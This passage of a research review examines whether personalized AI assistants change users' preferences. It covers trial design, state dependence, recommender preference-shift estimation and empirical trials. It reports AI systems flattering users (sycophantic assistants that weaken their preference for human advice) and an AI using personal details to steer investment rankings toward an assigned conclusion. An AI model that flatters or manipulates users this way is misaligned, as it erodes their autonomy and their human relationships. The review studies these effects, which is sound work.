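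ITIF also argues that constant requests for permission make tools tiresome to use, and that complex rules favor large companies over start-ups. It compares current worries to those of the 2000s, when activists called radio tags in shops "spy chips". Similar tags are now common in toll systems and hotel key cards. ITIF concludes that governments should regulate harmful outcomes rather than memory or personalization itself. It still supports transparency, user control over memory, data portability and, where feasible, the right to opt out.

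Companies that sell assistants help fund ITIF. Its *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta and Microsoft among donors of more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. Those donors would benefit from the policy ITIF recommends, though this doesn't refute its arguments.

Gârbacea, a researcher at the University of Chicago, adds that refusing to personalize is also a form of influence. If 60 percent of raters like direct answers and 40 percent like careful qualifications, a model trained on the average will tend to give everyone direct answers. A cap that used this model as its baseline would not count pressure toward majority tastes as influence. Gârbacea also reports that personalized models did 15 to 30 percent better on the LaMP benchmark. This is a real benefit, but it doesn't show how users change over months.

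These are good reasons not to restrict memory as such, but weaker reasons not to limit influence. ITIF stresses that people can always override a recommendation. Oberman replies that this describes a single exchange, whereas reliance can grow over a whole relationship. People also can't override a warning they never saw. ITIF treats continued use as evidence that people value personalization, but using the product may have helped create that preference. If regulators wait for demonstrable harm, they will probably act too late for someone like Dana, whose loss builds up over months and would be hard to prove.

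However, ITIF is right about permission prompts. Dana would have agreed every time the assistant asked to keep its answers short and kind. Strict caps could also block teaching and therapy that people want. Zhou and colleagues warn that broad constraints may make systems refuse harmless requests.

The 2022 proposal by Carroll and colleagues suggests a more modest use for a numerical limit: a large departure from the baseline would lead to an investigation rather than an automatic ban. In Dana's case, the assistant might first ask, as Lang's advisor would, why she no longer prefers her brother. If she had a good reason, it could carry on as before. To set the threshold, its developers would still need a reasonable estimate of how much people like her change without an assistant.

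## What would show that the assistant caused a change in preference?

Nobody can observe what Dana would want today if she had never used the assistant, and her chat history doesn't reveal it. Suppose she had two conversations in the first week, but by the third month has five a week and gives more thumbs-ups. The assistant may have caused this by agreeing with her until she preferred talking to it over talking to her brother. She may also have liked confiding in writing all along, and used the assistant more as it learned how she wanted to be answered. Or her brother may have started working nights and become harder to reach. Her chat history would look much the same in all three cases.

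### Three explanations for one record

Economists faced this problem with employment records. People who had a job last year are more likely to have one this year, which may be because working changes people or because some people were always more likely to work. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, illustrated the difficulty with urns of red and black balls. Each person repeatedly draws a ball from their own urn and puts it back. If a red ball stands for an evening with the assistant, three of his urns match the three accounts of Dana.

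| What happens to the urns | What it represents | Dana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Each person has a different mix, which never changes | Lasting differences between people | She always liked confiding in writing |
| Everyone starts with the same mix, and each red draw adds red balls | Experience makes its own repetition more likely | Each chat makes the next one more likely |
| Everyone starts with the same mix, and chance replaces some balls after every draw, whatever its color | Change unrelated to the experience | Her brother's working hours change |

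In every row, people who drew red before are more likely to draw it again. Heckman calls only the second case true state dependence. In his data on married women, earlier employment affected current employment among those past childbearing age, but methods that did not adequately account for differences between women greatly overstated the effect. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2009), in *State Dependence and Alternative Explanations for Consumer Inertia*, describe the same difficulty with brand loyalty, since shoppers who keep buying one product may have grown attached to it or may have liked it from the start.

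Even true state dependence does not always involve a change in preference, because Heckman's definition also covers experiences that alter prices or constraints. If Dana stops calling her brother because she chats with the assistant instead, and he then stops asking how she is, the chats have changed her options. She may then turn to the assistant every evening even though she would still prefer an attentive brother.

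A longer record of the same kind would not settle the matter. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who knows exactly what someone would do in every situation. The behavior would fit a person who pursues a goal competently and, equally well, a person who wants the opposite and always picks the worst means of getting it. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are about equally simple. Less extreme versions of this ambiguity are common. We would expect Dana's midnight chats from someone who wants company and gets it, but also from someone who wants to sleep and can't stop typing.

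### What engagement, satisfaction and prediction leave open

Companies already track how much people use a product, but a lasting increase may not mean that people's tastes have changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports an example from a field experiment. For one week, a short-video platform gave a ranking boost between 1 and 5 a.m. to clips of celebrities urging viewers to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent among users assigned to the campaign, and their overall use stayed higher for weeks after it ended.

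The reminders had changed only about 0.25 percent of the videos recommended to these users each day. Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had been showing some people less celebrity content than they would have liked, learned this from their reactions, and went on recommending related videos. Viewing of live streams, which the recommender did not control, did not change significantly. If this explanation is right, the campaign caused the extra viewing mostly by giving the system information about tastes that users already had. Someone looking only at the usage figures could easily have concluded that the week-long campaign had given people a new taste for celebrity content.

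Dana's satisfaction ratings are similarly inconclusive, since they rise if the assistant serves her better and also if it makes her easier to please. If the assistant gets better at predicting her choices, it may have learned her preferences, or it may have made them more predictable, as the recommenders in Krueger and colleagues' simulations did with their users.

Usage figures don't measure causal effects. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) noted in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* that recommendations accounted for up to a third of traffic on some of the most popular websites, but little was known about how much of it would have occurred anyway, for instance through search. They considered randomized experiments the ideal way to find out, but said such experiments are costly and can inconvenience users.

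### A trial with three arms

A strong trial would randomly assign people to use no assistant, a plain assistant or a personalized one. Random assignment makes the three groups similar on average in everything else, including their existing tastes and events in their lives. Comparing the first two groups then shows the effect of using an assistant at all, and comparing the last two shows what personalization adds.

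The control group without an assistant is the hardest to arrange. Akbulut and colleagues did not include one in their five-day trial, which compared a plain chatbot with two personalized ones. Where all three groups changed in the same way, the cause may have been the chatbots, or it may have been spending five days thinking about relationships and answering surveys.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, created such an arm by paying 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, one group for two weeks and the other for one day. Because both groups had to stop, participants had less reason to guess which answers the researchers hoped for. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Among those who finished, 81 percent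 of the two-week group complied fully, compared with 92 percent of the one-day group.

This design measures the effect of stopping, which may not be the reverse of the effect of starting. Dana's brother won't necessarily resume his evening calls because she deleted an app. To measure the effect of starting, researchers need people who don't yet use assistants, and Zhao and colleagues point out that such people are becoming harder to find.

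Researchers also have to decide what the no-assistant group should do instead. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) gave that group nothing to do between the first and last surveys, while the other groups discussed personal problems in twelve sessions. A difference between the groups could come partly from dwelling on the problems. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had its control group play word games, which equalizes the daily effort, though 40 of the 65 players who answered a later survey had kept playing after the study ended. For a question like Dana's, writing about the same problems in a private diary would probably be a closer match.

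The two assistants should differ only in what they know about the user. In the first session of Akbulut and colleagues' study, the memory-based chatbot had no memories yet, but its users were already less inclined to follow its advice than users of the plain one. The researchers suspect this was because of its instructions on how to personalize, which the plain chatbot did not have. Giving the plain assistant the same instructions with an uninformative profile would avoid this problem.

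### What to measure, and when

The researchers should ask about preferences themselves, because the assistant could word the question in its own favor. The assistant should never see the answers, since it could adapt to them. The question must also stay the same throughout. Ibrahim and colleagues first asked participants about AI chatbots in general and later about the particular chatbot they were using, so the first answer could not serve as a true baseline for the later ones.

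Studies should ask about beliefs separately from preferences. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate a human stranger and an AI on emotional support, judgment, confidentiality and advice, and to choose one of them to talk to. They then assigned each person a partner at random, regardless of that choice. After a five-minute chat, participants rated their partner again and said whom they would choose in future. This design can show whether beliefs and choices change together, but not whether one causes the other. Researchers could test that by giving a random half of each arm accurate information about both options. If Dana learned how often assistants take the user's side and then went back to her brother, a belief had probably sustained her preference for the assistant.

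A trial should measure choices that have consequences, because people can say in a survey that they would call their brother without having to do it. The trial could offer each participant half an hour the next evening with either a relative or an assistant, and arrange whichever they pick. Everyone should be offered the same new assistant, with no memory of anybody. Otherwise, people in the personalized arm might choose their own assistant because it has become more useful to them, which is a good reason to choose it and doesn't require any change in preference.

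Shi and colleagues warn that a choice made right after a conversation may reflect only how recent the conversation was. Some participants who had not got the partner they asked for may also have strategically requested the opposite of what they wanted. A washout, which is a period without the assistant, addresses the problem of recency. *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (2026) describes a trial of AI exercise partners that included three months after the support ended, partly because some persuasive techniques weaken people's own motivation, so that they do less once the technique is withdrawn. The sleep-reminder experiment suggests that adaptive systems need more than a washout, because if the old assistant returns with its memory intact, an increase in use may reflect what it learned about the person earlier.

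Finally, the researchers should tell participants which arm they were in, show them the pattern of replies they received, and report how much preferences changed on average in each arm. After this disclosure, they should ask whether participants approve of their current preference and of how it came about. Disclosure may change the preference, so a randomly selected half should make a final choice before hearing the explanation.

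### A worked example

Suppose a trial assigns 1,000 people to each arm and asks them whether they prefer advice from an assistant or from the person they would normally ask. These invented figures show the share who prefer the assistant.

| Arm | Start | End of use | After washout |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 30% | 32% | 32% |
| Plain assistant | 30% | 40% | 36% |
| Personalized assistant | 30% | 46% | 37% |

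The share in the no-assistant arm rose by 2 points (32 − 30). This background drift includes the effects of news about AI and events in people's lives, and any effect of the survey itself. Exposure to a plain assistant added 8 points (40 − 32), and personalization added another 6 (46 − 40). A company that looked only at its personalized users would see a rise of 16 points and could attribute all of it to personalization, which would be more than twice the true effect.

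After the washout, half of the exposure effect remains (36 − 32 = 4 points), but only a sixth of the personalization effect (37 − 36 = 1 point). Effects that fade can still matter, because even if Dana's preference for the assistant lasts only as long as she uses it, she may miss a family holiday in that time.

The 8 points also include people who simply found out that they like an assistant's advice. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models such discovery, and its main result is that more experience doesn't always teach people more about their own preferences, because how much they learn depends on how varied the experience is. Someone who asks the assistant about every quarrel and never asks her brother learns little about which of them she would rather ask. The trial could give the no-assistant arm a few sessions with an assistant just before a final choice,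 to see how much of the gap comes from unfamiliarity.

With 1,000 people per arm, the 95 percent margin of error on a difference between two arms is about 4 points. The effects of 8 and 6 points are clear, the lasting effect of 4 points is borderline, and the lasting effect of 1 point could easily be zero or negative. The trial would need about 36,000 people per arm to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 1 point, though using each person's first answer in the analysis would reduce that number.

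The averages also don't show who changed. An effect of 8 points could mean that the assistant persuaded 80 people in 1,000, or that it persuaded 200 and dissuaded 120. A trial can estimate how assistants affect people like Dana on average, but it doesn't show how her own assistant affected her.

### How entrenchment would look

In a trial, the sign of entrenchment is less change in the assistant arm than in the no-assistant arm. A second hypothetical trial might enroll people who have just quarreled with a relative and would rather wait for an apology than call. Suppose that a month later, 60 percent of those without an assistant still prefer to wait, compared with 85 percent of those with a personalized one. Only 15 percent of the personalized arm softened, when 40 percent would have without the assistant, so looking at that arm alone would wrongly suggest that the assistant helped.

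Comparing the share of people who hold a preference in each arm can also miss entrenchment. Suppose the share who prefer the assistant rises from 30 to 32 percent in both arms. Out of every hundred people without an assistant, 12 stopped preferring it and 14 started, while out of every hundred users, 2 stopped and 4 started. So 26 people changed their minds in the first arm and only 6 in the second, a difference researchers can detect only by following individuals.

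Entrenchment can make a preference firmer without changing how anyone ranks the options. To detect it, researchers could ask how large an inconvenience or payment would lead a person to choose the other option. They could also give both arms the same good reason to reconsider, such as a friendly message from the relative, and see who does.

### Estimating shifts before anyone uses the system

Trials are slow, and some people have already experienced a harmful effect by the time a trial detects it. In their 2022 paper on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues try to predict from existing records how a new system would change its users' preferences. The records list which items each person saw and which one they picked. At every step, a neural network estimates the person's current preferences from their history so far. A separate formula, the choice model, uses those preferences to calculate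 how likely the person is to pick each item on display. Training adjusts the network until the predictions match what people picked.

Researchers can test a recommender that nobody has used yet on a simulated person. They let the recommender choose items to show, use a model to predict which one the person would pick, add that pick to the person's history, and repeat. They can also estimate someone's original preferences from later choices, then simulate how those preferences would have developed if that person had used a different system from the start.

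For comparison, Carroll and colleagues define "natural preference shifts" as the changes people would undergo if they knew about all the available content and had full control over how their preferences developed. Since no such people exist, the random recommender from their list of safe shifts stands in for this ideal. They measure the distance between a tested recommender's effects and the random one's as

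D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · ũₜ],

where xₜ is the item the person picks at step t, uₜ is their preferences under the recommender being tested, and ũₜ is the preferences they would have had with random items. The products give the value of the item to each version of the person. If someone picks a video that they now value at 8 but would otherwise have valued at 5, that step adds 3 to the distance.

The last column shows the distances the formula gives for the simulated users, whose true preferences the researchers knew. Each distance is the difference between the two scores.

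| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by natural preferences | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes immediate engagement | 5.71 | 2.01 | 3.70 |
| Maximizes long-run engagement | 7.49 | −1.09 | 8.58 |
| Maximizes long-run engagement, with a penalty for unsafe shifts | 5.28 | 4.57 | 0.71 |

The recommender with the highest engagement moved people furthest, so far that they were choosing things they would have disliked under their natural preferences. These figures come from the true preferences. The learned model ranked the two long-run recommenders correctly but estimated the distance for the unpenalized one at 3.53, less than half the true 8.58. In this simulation, the model was more reliable for identifying which system shifts people more than for estimating the size of the shift.

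The formula also differs from distance in the ordinary sense. It uses only the items a person picked, so the distance between two very different sets of preferences is zero if they agree about those items. The distance can also be negative. The penalized recommender's distance from users' initial preferences is 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93, because users valued what they picked less than they would have at the start.

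### What the model has to assume

Carroll and colleagues assume a known choice model, in which the probability that a person picks an item rises exponentially with how much they value it. They explain that inferring preferences from choices would be too difficult without some such assumption. But if people click on alarming headlines they don't value, the model will count those clicks as a preference for alarming headlines. If a new system then uses more of these headlines, the model's estimates will show a shift in preferences.

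The researchers also tried a choice model that was somewhat wrong. The estimates remained fairly good, and errors in predicting choices gave some warning of the problem. But Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that a wrong model may give no such warning, because two models can predict every click equally well and still imply different preferences. The method can therefore estimate how preferences change if the choice model is right, but it can't show that the model is right.

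Random recommendations are not a neutral baseline either. The simulated users who saw random items drifted toward the opposite end of the range from those who used the engagement-maximizing systems. Real people who saw random videos would also be responding to what creators had chosen to make, and creators might have made much of it to suit an existing algorithm. The comparison shows how far a system departs from random selection, but not how people would change if they had no recommender or were fully informed.

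The equivalent for an assistant is even less clear, since random replies to Dana's account of the quarrel would be useless. A plain assistant might serve as the baseline, but it has its own effect, which was 8 points in the worked example. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) proposes models of how content changes taste. It leaves estimating the models from real data to future work, and suggests doing so with the econometrics of state dependence or with online experiments. Such models may be most useful for deciding which systems to trial first.

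### Errors that randomization does not remove

People sometimes misreport their preferences, for example by clicking the wrong box. If one answer in ten is wrong at random, every difference between trial arms shrinks by a fifth, so a true effect of 8 points appears as 6.4. The same errors inflate counts of individual changes, because someone whose preference never moves still gives two different answers with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 percent. Asking everyone twice within a few days, before the trial starts, gives an estimate of this error. Some real change is also normal, as the surveys behind HorizonBench suggest.

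The questions may also influence the answers, as in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments with bets. Kanwal and Tran conclude that measuring a preference is itself an intervention. In three of Shi and colleagues' studies, between 63 and 76 percent of participants chose to confide in an AI rather than a human stranger. In a fourth, which asked about talking to a human but didn't say the human was a stranger, more people preferred the human. Asking Dana every week whom she would rather talk to might remind her to call her brother. Asking all arms the same questions equalizes that effect unless the assistant changes how people respond to the reminder. To check, researchers could wait until the end to question a randomly chosen group within each arm.

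Dropout can bias a randomized comparison, because the people who stay may differ between arms. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, 85.9 percent of the two-week group completed the last survey of the main study, but only 74.3 percent of the one-day group did, and they had been promised a much smaller bonus. The one-month study in *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026) began with 31 people and ended with 15. In the worked example, if a fifth of the personalized arm had quit and the 46 percent described only those who stayed, the true share would be about 37 percent if none of the quitters preferred the assistant and about 57 percent if all of them did. The combined effect of exposure and personalization could then be anywhere from 5 to 25 points. Similar dropout rates in every arm make this bias less likely but don't rule it out, because one assistant may drive away skeptics and another its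 most dependent users.

A trial's results can also be misleading if what happens in one arm affects the others. Luo and colleagues explain how this can happen with an adaptive system. Their platform trained its recommender on data from all users, so what it learned from people who saw the campaign could change what it recommended to those who didn't. They think this made their estimates too low, though probably not by much, because only 10 percent of users were in the campaign. Developers testing an assistant could avoid this problem by not updating the shared model during the trial. Effects that spread through families are harder to prevent. If Dana's assistant takes up her evenings, her brother has fewer conversations with her, even if he is in the no-assistant arm. Assigning whole households or families to the same arm would help.

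### The ethics of trying to change people

A trial of preference shaping exposes some people to an influence that may be bad for them. Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics in which the user was considering or had taken an unwise step, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, because uncritical approval was most likely to affect those decisions. Participants in one arm then discussed these topics with a chatbot designed to approve. Withholding an assistant can also harm people who rely on it for support and have nobody else.

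Small pilots reduce the risk to participants. Akbulut and colleagues ran a two-day pilot with 119 people and noticed that the model sometimes intensified the emotions in a conversation. They changed its instructions in every arm before the main trial. Such a correction is clearly right, but it means that a trial may test a safer assistant than the ones people use at home.

Full consent is difficult because people who know that a study is about whether AI changes their preferences may watch themselves more closely or answer as they think they should. Researchers can describe the risks in advance without naming the hypothesis, let participants leave at any time, and explain the rest afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues told everyone, including those who had dropped out, which version they had used, and offered to delete their data, but deletion would not restore anyone's earlier preferences.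 In the worked example, personalization raises the number of people in its arm who prefer the assistant by about 50 per thousand, and the researchers could not tell these people apart from those who would have come to prefer it anyway.

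## What have trials with conversational assistants found?

Each of the main trials tests part of that design, but none has had every arm. Researchers have varied features such as memory, agreement and warmth, and the results depend heavily on which one.

### Memory and profiles

The five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind is the most direct test of personalization. Each day, participants spent 15 to 20 minutes asking a chatbot for advice on a set topic, such as personal boundaries or how to repair a strained relationship. The chatbot retained nothing between sessions for one group, received summaries of earlier conversations for a second, and received the persona based on the intake survey for a third. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 999 finished all five, and the analysis covers 992 of them. Dropout did not differ significantly between the groups.

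Participants noticed the personalization. Compared with the plain version, they rated the memory version 0.67 standard deviations more personalized and the profile version 0.79 standard deviations more. By convention, a difference of 0.2 on this measure, Cohen's d, is small and 0.5 is medium.

Even so, personalization had no detectable effect on most outcomes. Participants felt closer to the chatbot after each session, by 0.15 points on average, or 0.6 points between the first session and the fifth, and the increase was about the same in all three groups. Average closeness was 4.16 with the plain chatbot, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the profile, differences that chance could easily explain. Participants also came to see the chatbot as more competent and more useful, whichever version they used. The lack of a group without an assistant matters little here, because people have to use a chatbot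 before they can grow close to it.

Where personalization made a difference, it sometimes made people more cautious. After the first session, users of the memory and profile versions were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice than users of the plain version (d = 0.35 and 0.41), perhaps because of the instructions on how to personalize. Willingness to follow advice then rose in every group. It rose fastest in the profile group, whose gap with the plain group shrank from 0.39 points to about 0.19 by the fifth session. By the end, people in all groups were more likely to say it is acceptable to seek advice, care or friendship from a chatbot. Approval of seeking advice was slightly weaker in both personalized groups than in the plain group.

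Memory may also have led people to reveal more. With each successive session, participants volunteered about 0.16 more personal details to the plain chatbot and 0.25 more to the one with memory, although both groups described their conversations as equally intimate. This was one of many exploratory comparisons, so the difference needs confirmation.

The result closest to Dana's case concerns how comfortable people are asking other people for advice. Participants rated how comfortable they would be asking a chatbot, an acquaintance, a friend or an expert for personal advice. After five days, they were most comfortable asking the chatbot. Comfort with human advisers had fallen in the plain and memory groups but not in the profile group. The profile group ended up more comfortable asking experts than the plain group (d = 0.29). The difference for friends was similar (d = 0.25) but not statistically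 significant after correction for multiple tests.

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot with a large file on someone seems mechanical, so people don't treat it as a substitute for a human adviser, whereas one that remembers yesterday's conversation seems more like a friend. If so, Dana's assistant is more like the chatbot that remembers conversations. But the trial did not test this explanation. It also had no group without an assistant, so we can't be sure that the chatbots caused the fall in comfort with human advice.

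A longer trial also found few effects of memory. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to an assistant for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly varied whether the assistant remembered earlier chats, whether the topics were personal or political, and how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. To control how strongly it did so, they found a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to friendly, self-disclosing replies. Adding this direction made the assistant warmer, and subtracting it made the assistant more distant.

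Users noticed the memory, rating it 84 out of 100 when it was on and 33 when it was off. But memory did not change how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the assistant, or their emotional and social health. It moved them 3 points on a 100-point scale toward seeing the assistant as a friend rather than a tool, and 4.5 points toward thinking that AI seems conscious. Warmth had much larger effects on both measures, of 14.5 and 11 points. Even among people whose assistant had no memory, those with a warmer version rated it 13 points more personalized. So Dana might feel that her assistant knows her well partly because of the tone she asked for.

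These results do not show that memory is harmless. The DeepMind trial could reliably detect effects of about 0.3 standard deviations, but could have missed smaller ones. Its chatbots were also instructed not to escalate emotions or speculate about users beyond what the users had said. In the tests by Jain and colleagues, a memory profile made several models more likely to take the user's side. If memory affects people mainly by making assistants more agreeable, a trial with carefully instructed chatbots could miss the effect. Neither trial varied memory and agreement together.

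### Agreement without memory

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* tests the effect of agreement separately from that of memory. The assistants in its five studies were all GPT-4o with different instructions. The sycophantic one supported whatever the user thought. The neutral one offered several perspectives, and a second step removed any validating language from its replies. Some studies added a challenging assistant that looked for flaws in the user's reasoning. In the main trial, no assistant remembered earlier conversations, so the results can't be due to stored information about the user.

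In that trial, 1,364 American adults used one of the three assistants for three weeks or used none. Each week, users rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their assistant and from close friends and family. They still preferred people, but by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one (d = 0.19). If we picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the user of the sycophantic assistant would have the weaker preference for people about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if sycophancy had no effect. The difference appeared early and lasted throughout the three weeks.

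Users of the sycophantic assistant were also less satisfied with their real social interactions, at 5.51 points compared with 5.70 (d = 0.20). They did not spend less time with other people or feel significantly less understood by them. But they felt nearly as well understood by the assistant as by other people, with a gap of only 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that this narrower gap accounts for 41 percent of the effect on satisfaction. That estimate is less certain than the effect itself, because the researchers randomly assigned the assistants but not how understood people felt.

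Another possible explanation is that an assistant that always takes the user's side worsens their opinion of the people they quarrel with. The researchers tested this in a separate experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, users of the sycophantic assistant did not blame the other person more than users of the neutral one did. This is mildly reassuring about the assistant's effect on Dana's opinion of her sister, but Dana had three months of such conversations rather than one.

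The effects were small, and several expected ones did not appear. Of the trial's four primary outcomes, only the preference for AI over people as a source of advice clearly changed. The sycophantic assistant did not measurably reduce people's intellectual humility or their sense that others understood them, and the evidence that it inflated their view of themselves was weak at best. Satisfaction with social interactions was a preregistered exploratory measure. The effects were not concentrated among people with weak social ties.

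Two shorter studies suggest how an agreeable assistant might compete with a confidant like Dana's brother. In one, 592 people discussed a personal situation with an assistant and then imagined discussing it with someone they would normally ask. After talking to the sycophantic version, they expected to need more effort to be understood in that conversation (d = 0.18) and were more likely to feel that they had already talked about the matter enough (d = 0.26). In the other, 500 people briefly tried all three assistants without labels and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6 percent, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A company that lets users choose an assistant's style could therefore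 end up giving them more agreement.

People also like assistants that share their opinions. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 British adults talk to an AI model for three to five minutes about a question such as whether to tax the rich more. The researchers randomly assigned the model a side. Participants found it more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive when it shared their opinion, but it changed their opinions more when it disagreed. Matching the model's personality to the user's had little benefit, and introverts gave the introverted model lower ratings than extroverts did.

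Some of the apparent opinion change may be a statistical artifact. People who give a strong answer to a survey often give a milder one the second time, for no particular reason. If a strong opponent of a tax talks to a model that favors it, this drift looks like persuasion, but if the model also opposes the tax, the drift makes the model look less persuasive. Eder and colleagues had no group that answered the questions twice without talking to a model, so we can't tell how much of the pattern this drift explains.

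Even if the pattern is real, agreement may still entrench opinions by keeping them from softening over time. The study could hardly have detected this, because few opinions would soften by themselves in five minutes, whereas Dana's grudge had months to fade.

### A month of ordinary use

Shi and colleagues studied ChatGPT use in a 28-day trial with OpenAI. They randomly assigned participants to talk to ChatGPT about personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked for at least five minutes a day. Before and after the trial, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could select both AI and a human, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

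| Topics | Chose AI, before | Chose AI, after | Chose a human, before | Chose a human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points in the personal group and fell by 1.2 points in the non-personal group, so talking about personal topics instead of non-personal ones raised it by an estimated 12.8 points. By the same calculation, personal topics reduced the share choosing a human by 8.8 points. A month of discussing non-personal topics with ChatGPT had almost no effect on either choice.

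The groups did not start out equal, however. Before the trial, the share of people who chose AI was 11.4 percentage points higher in the personal group than in the non-personal group. If the groups were of similar size, random assignment would rarely produce such a large gap. The exclusions may have contributed. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, the analysis includes only 981, or 39 percent. Many others never completed the surveys, missed too many daily tasks or hardly used the chatbot. People who disliked discussing private matters with a machine would have had more reason to drop out of the personal group, so those who stayed in it might have been more open to AI from the beginning.

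Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's starting preferences and still found that the odds of choosing AI at the end were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal one. The adjustment doesn't account for other traits that may distinguish the people who stayed, such as being easier to persuade. The 12.8 points are therefore good evidence of an effect, but its true size could be quite different.

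The trial also relied on what people said they would do and did not record whether anyone called a friend less often. At the end, 72.3 percent of the personal group still chose a human, and many of those who added AI may have wanted it only as a second option.

It is also unclear how much personal conversation the shift requires. Emotional support made up 43.1 percent of conversations in the personal group but 9.6 percent among people who could discuss anything. Yet the second group's preference for AI rose by 9.5 points, nearly as much as the personal group's. A few conversations about emotional support may be enough, or other kinds of conversation may have a similar effect.

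Agreement may have influenced participants' choices in this trial too. Across all groups, participants whose feelings ChatGPT validated more often were more likely to choose AI at the end, even after adjustment for their starting preference and topic. But the trial did not randomly assign validation. People who were already warming to ChatGPT probably told it more of their problems, and so received more validation.

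In five-minute experiments by Shi and colleagues, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a human stranger. The 24.6-point difference seems to suggest that five minutes with a chatbot strongly increases the preference for chatbots.

The participants' earlier choices suggest otherwise. By the paper's counts, 67.7 percent of the AI group had already chosen AI before the conversation, and talking to it raised that share by only 2.4 points. In the human group, the share choosing AI fell 16.7 points, from 62.2 to 45.5 percent. Most of the difference between the groups therefore came from people who talked to a stranger and became more willing to do so again. The wording of the question changed slightly between the two measurements, so these before-and-after figures are less reliable than the comparison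 between groups. Still, they suggest that experience with people can also shift preferences. One good conversation with her brother might change Dana's mind more than another evening with the assistant.

### Personal details as arguments

In the DeepMind trial, the chatbot used what it knew about people to help them think about relationships, but it had no conclusion to promote. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, tested an assistant that had one. They asked 240 Americans with investing experience to rank three real but anonymized drug companies as long-term investments, discuss them with an AI for up to ten minutes, and rank them again. The companies were about equally promising. The researchers gave the AI one of the six possible rankings to defend, regardless of what the participant thought.

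For half the participants, the AI connected its arguments to their job, income, household, age and values. For example, it might tell someone who values security that a company with steady sales would suit them for that reason. For the other half, it used the same company facts and sequence of arguments but left out the personal details. The researchers separately varied whether the AI matched its writing style to the participant's personality.

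Tailored arguments led 59.2 percent of participants to change their ranking, compared with 35.0 percent for untailored ones. Tailored arguments also reduced the distance between participants' rankings and the AI's by 1.48 on average, compared with 0.98 for untailored ones. This distance is the total number of places the companies would have to move to turn one ranking into the other, which is 0, 2 or 4 for three companies. Matching the writing style had no reliable effect.

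Tailoring did not detectably change how people rated the AI's intelligence, likeability, trustworthiness and correctness of advice, or how willing they were to use it again. But they rated its influence on them higher with tailored arguments (5.20 out of 7) than without (4.46). A company could have found some sign of the effect by asking users whether the assistant had influenced them, but not by asking only whether they were satisfied.

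Participants also rated how likely they would be to invest in each company, from 0 to 100. After the conversation, ratings of the AI's top choice rose relative to its bottom choice by 27.6 points with tailored arguments and 27.4 without. So tailoring changed how people ranked the companies but apparently not how likely they were to invest in them. The three companies were close competitors, so a slight push may have been enough to reverse the order of two of them. No real money was at stake, and the conversation was still on the screen when people ranked the companies again.

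These results fit the mostly null findings on memory. How an assistant uses personal information may matter more than whether it has any. The experiment also supports the earlier rule that an assistant may use personal data to explain something but not to argue for an outcome. That rule would allow most of what the DeepMind chatbots did and forbid the tailored arguments about stocks.

### Effect sizes and durations

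The table lists the main results in order of study length, shortest first. Each size is the difference the feature made, except in the row on repeated use, which gives the change per session.

| Length | Feature varied | Trial | Outcome | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 minutes | Sharing the user's opinion | Eder and colleagues | Trust in the model | 0.22 (standardized coefficient) |
| 5 minutes | AI instead of a stranger | Shi and colleagues | Share choosing AI next time | +24.6 points |
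| Up to 10 minutes | Tailored arguments | Rahman and colleagues | Share changing their ranking | +24.2 points |
| 5 days | Repeated use | Akbulut and colleagues | Closeness to the chatbot | +0.15 points per session (d = 0.19) |
| 5 days | Memory | Akbulut and colleagues | Closeness to the chatbot | Not significant (d = 0.03) |
| 3 weeks | Agreement | Ibrahim and colleagues | Lead of close others over AI as a source of advice | −0.37 points out of 7 (d = 0.19) |
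| 3 weeks | Agreement | Ibrahim and colleagues | Satisfaction with social interactions | −0.19 points out of 7 (d = 0.20) |
| 4 weeks | Personal instead of non-personal topics | Shi and colleagues | Share choosing AI for personal issues | +12.8 points |
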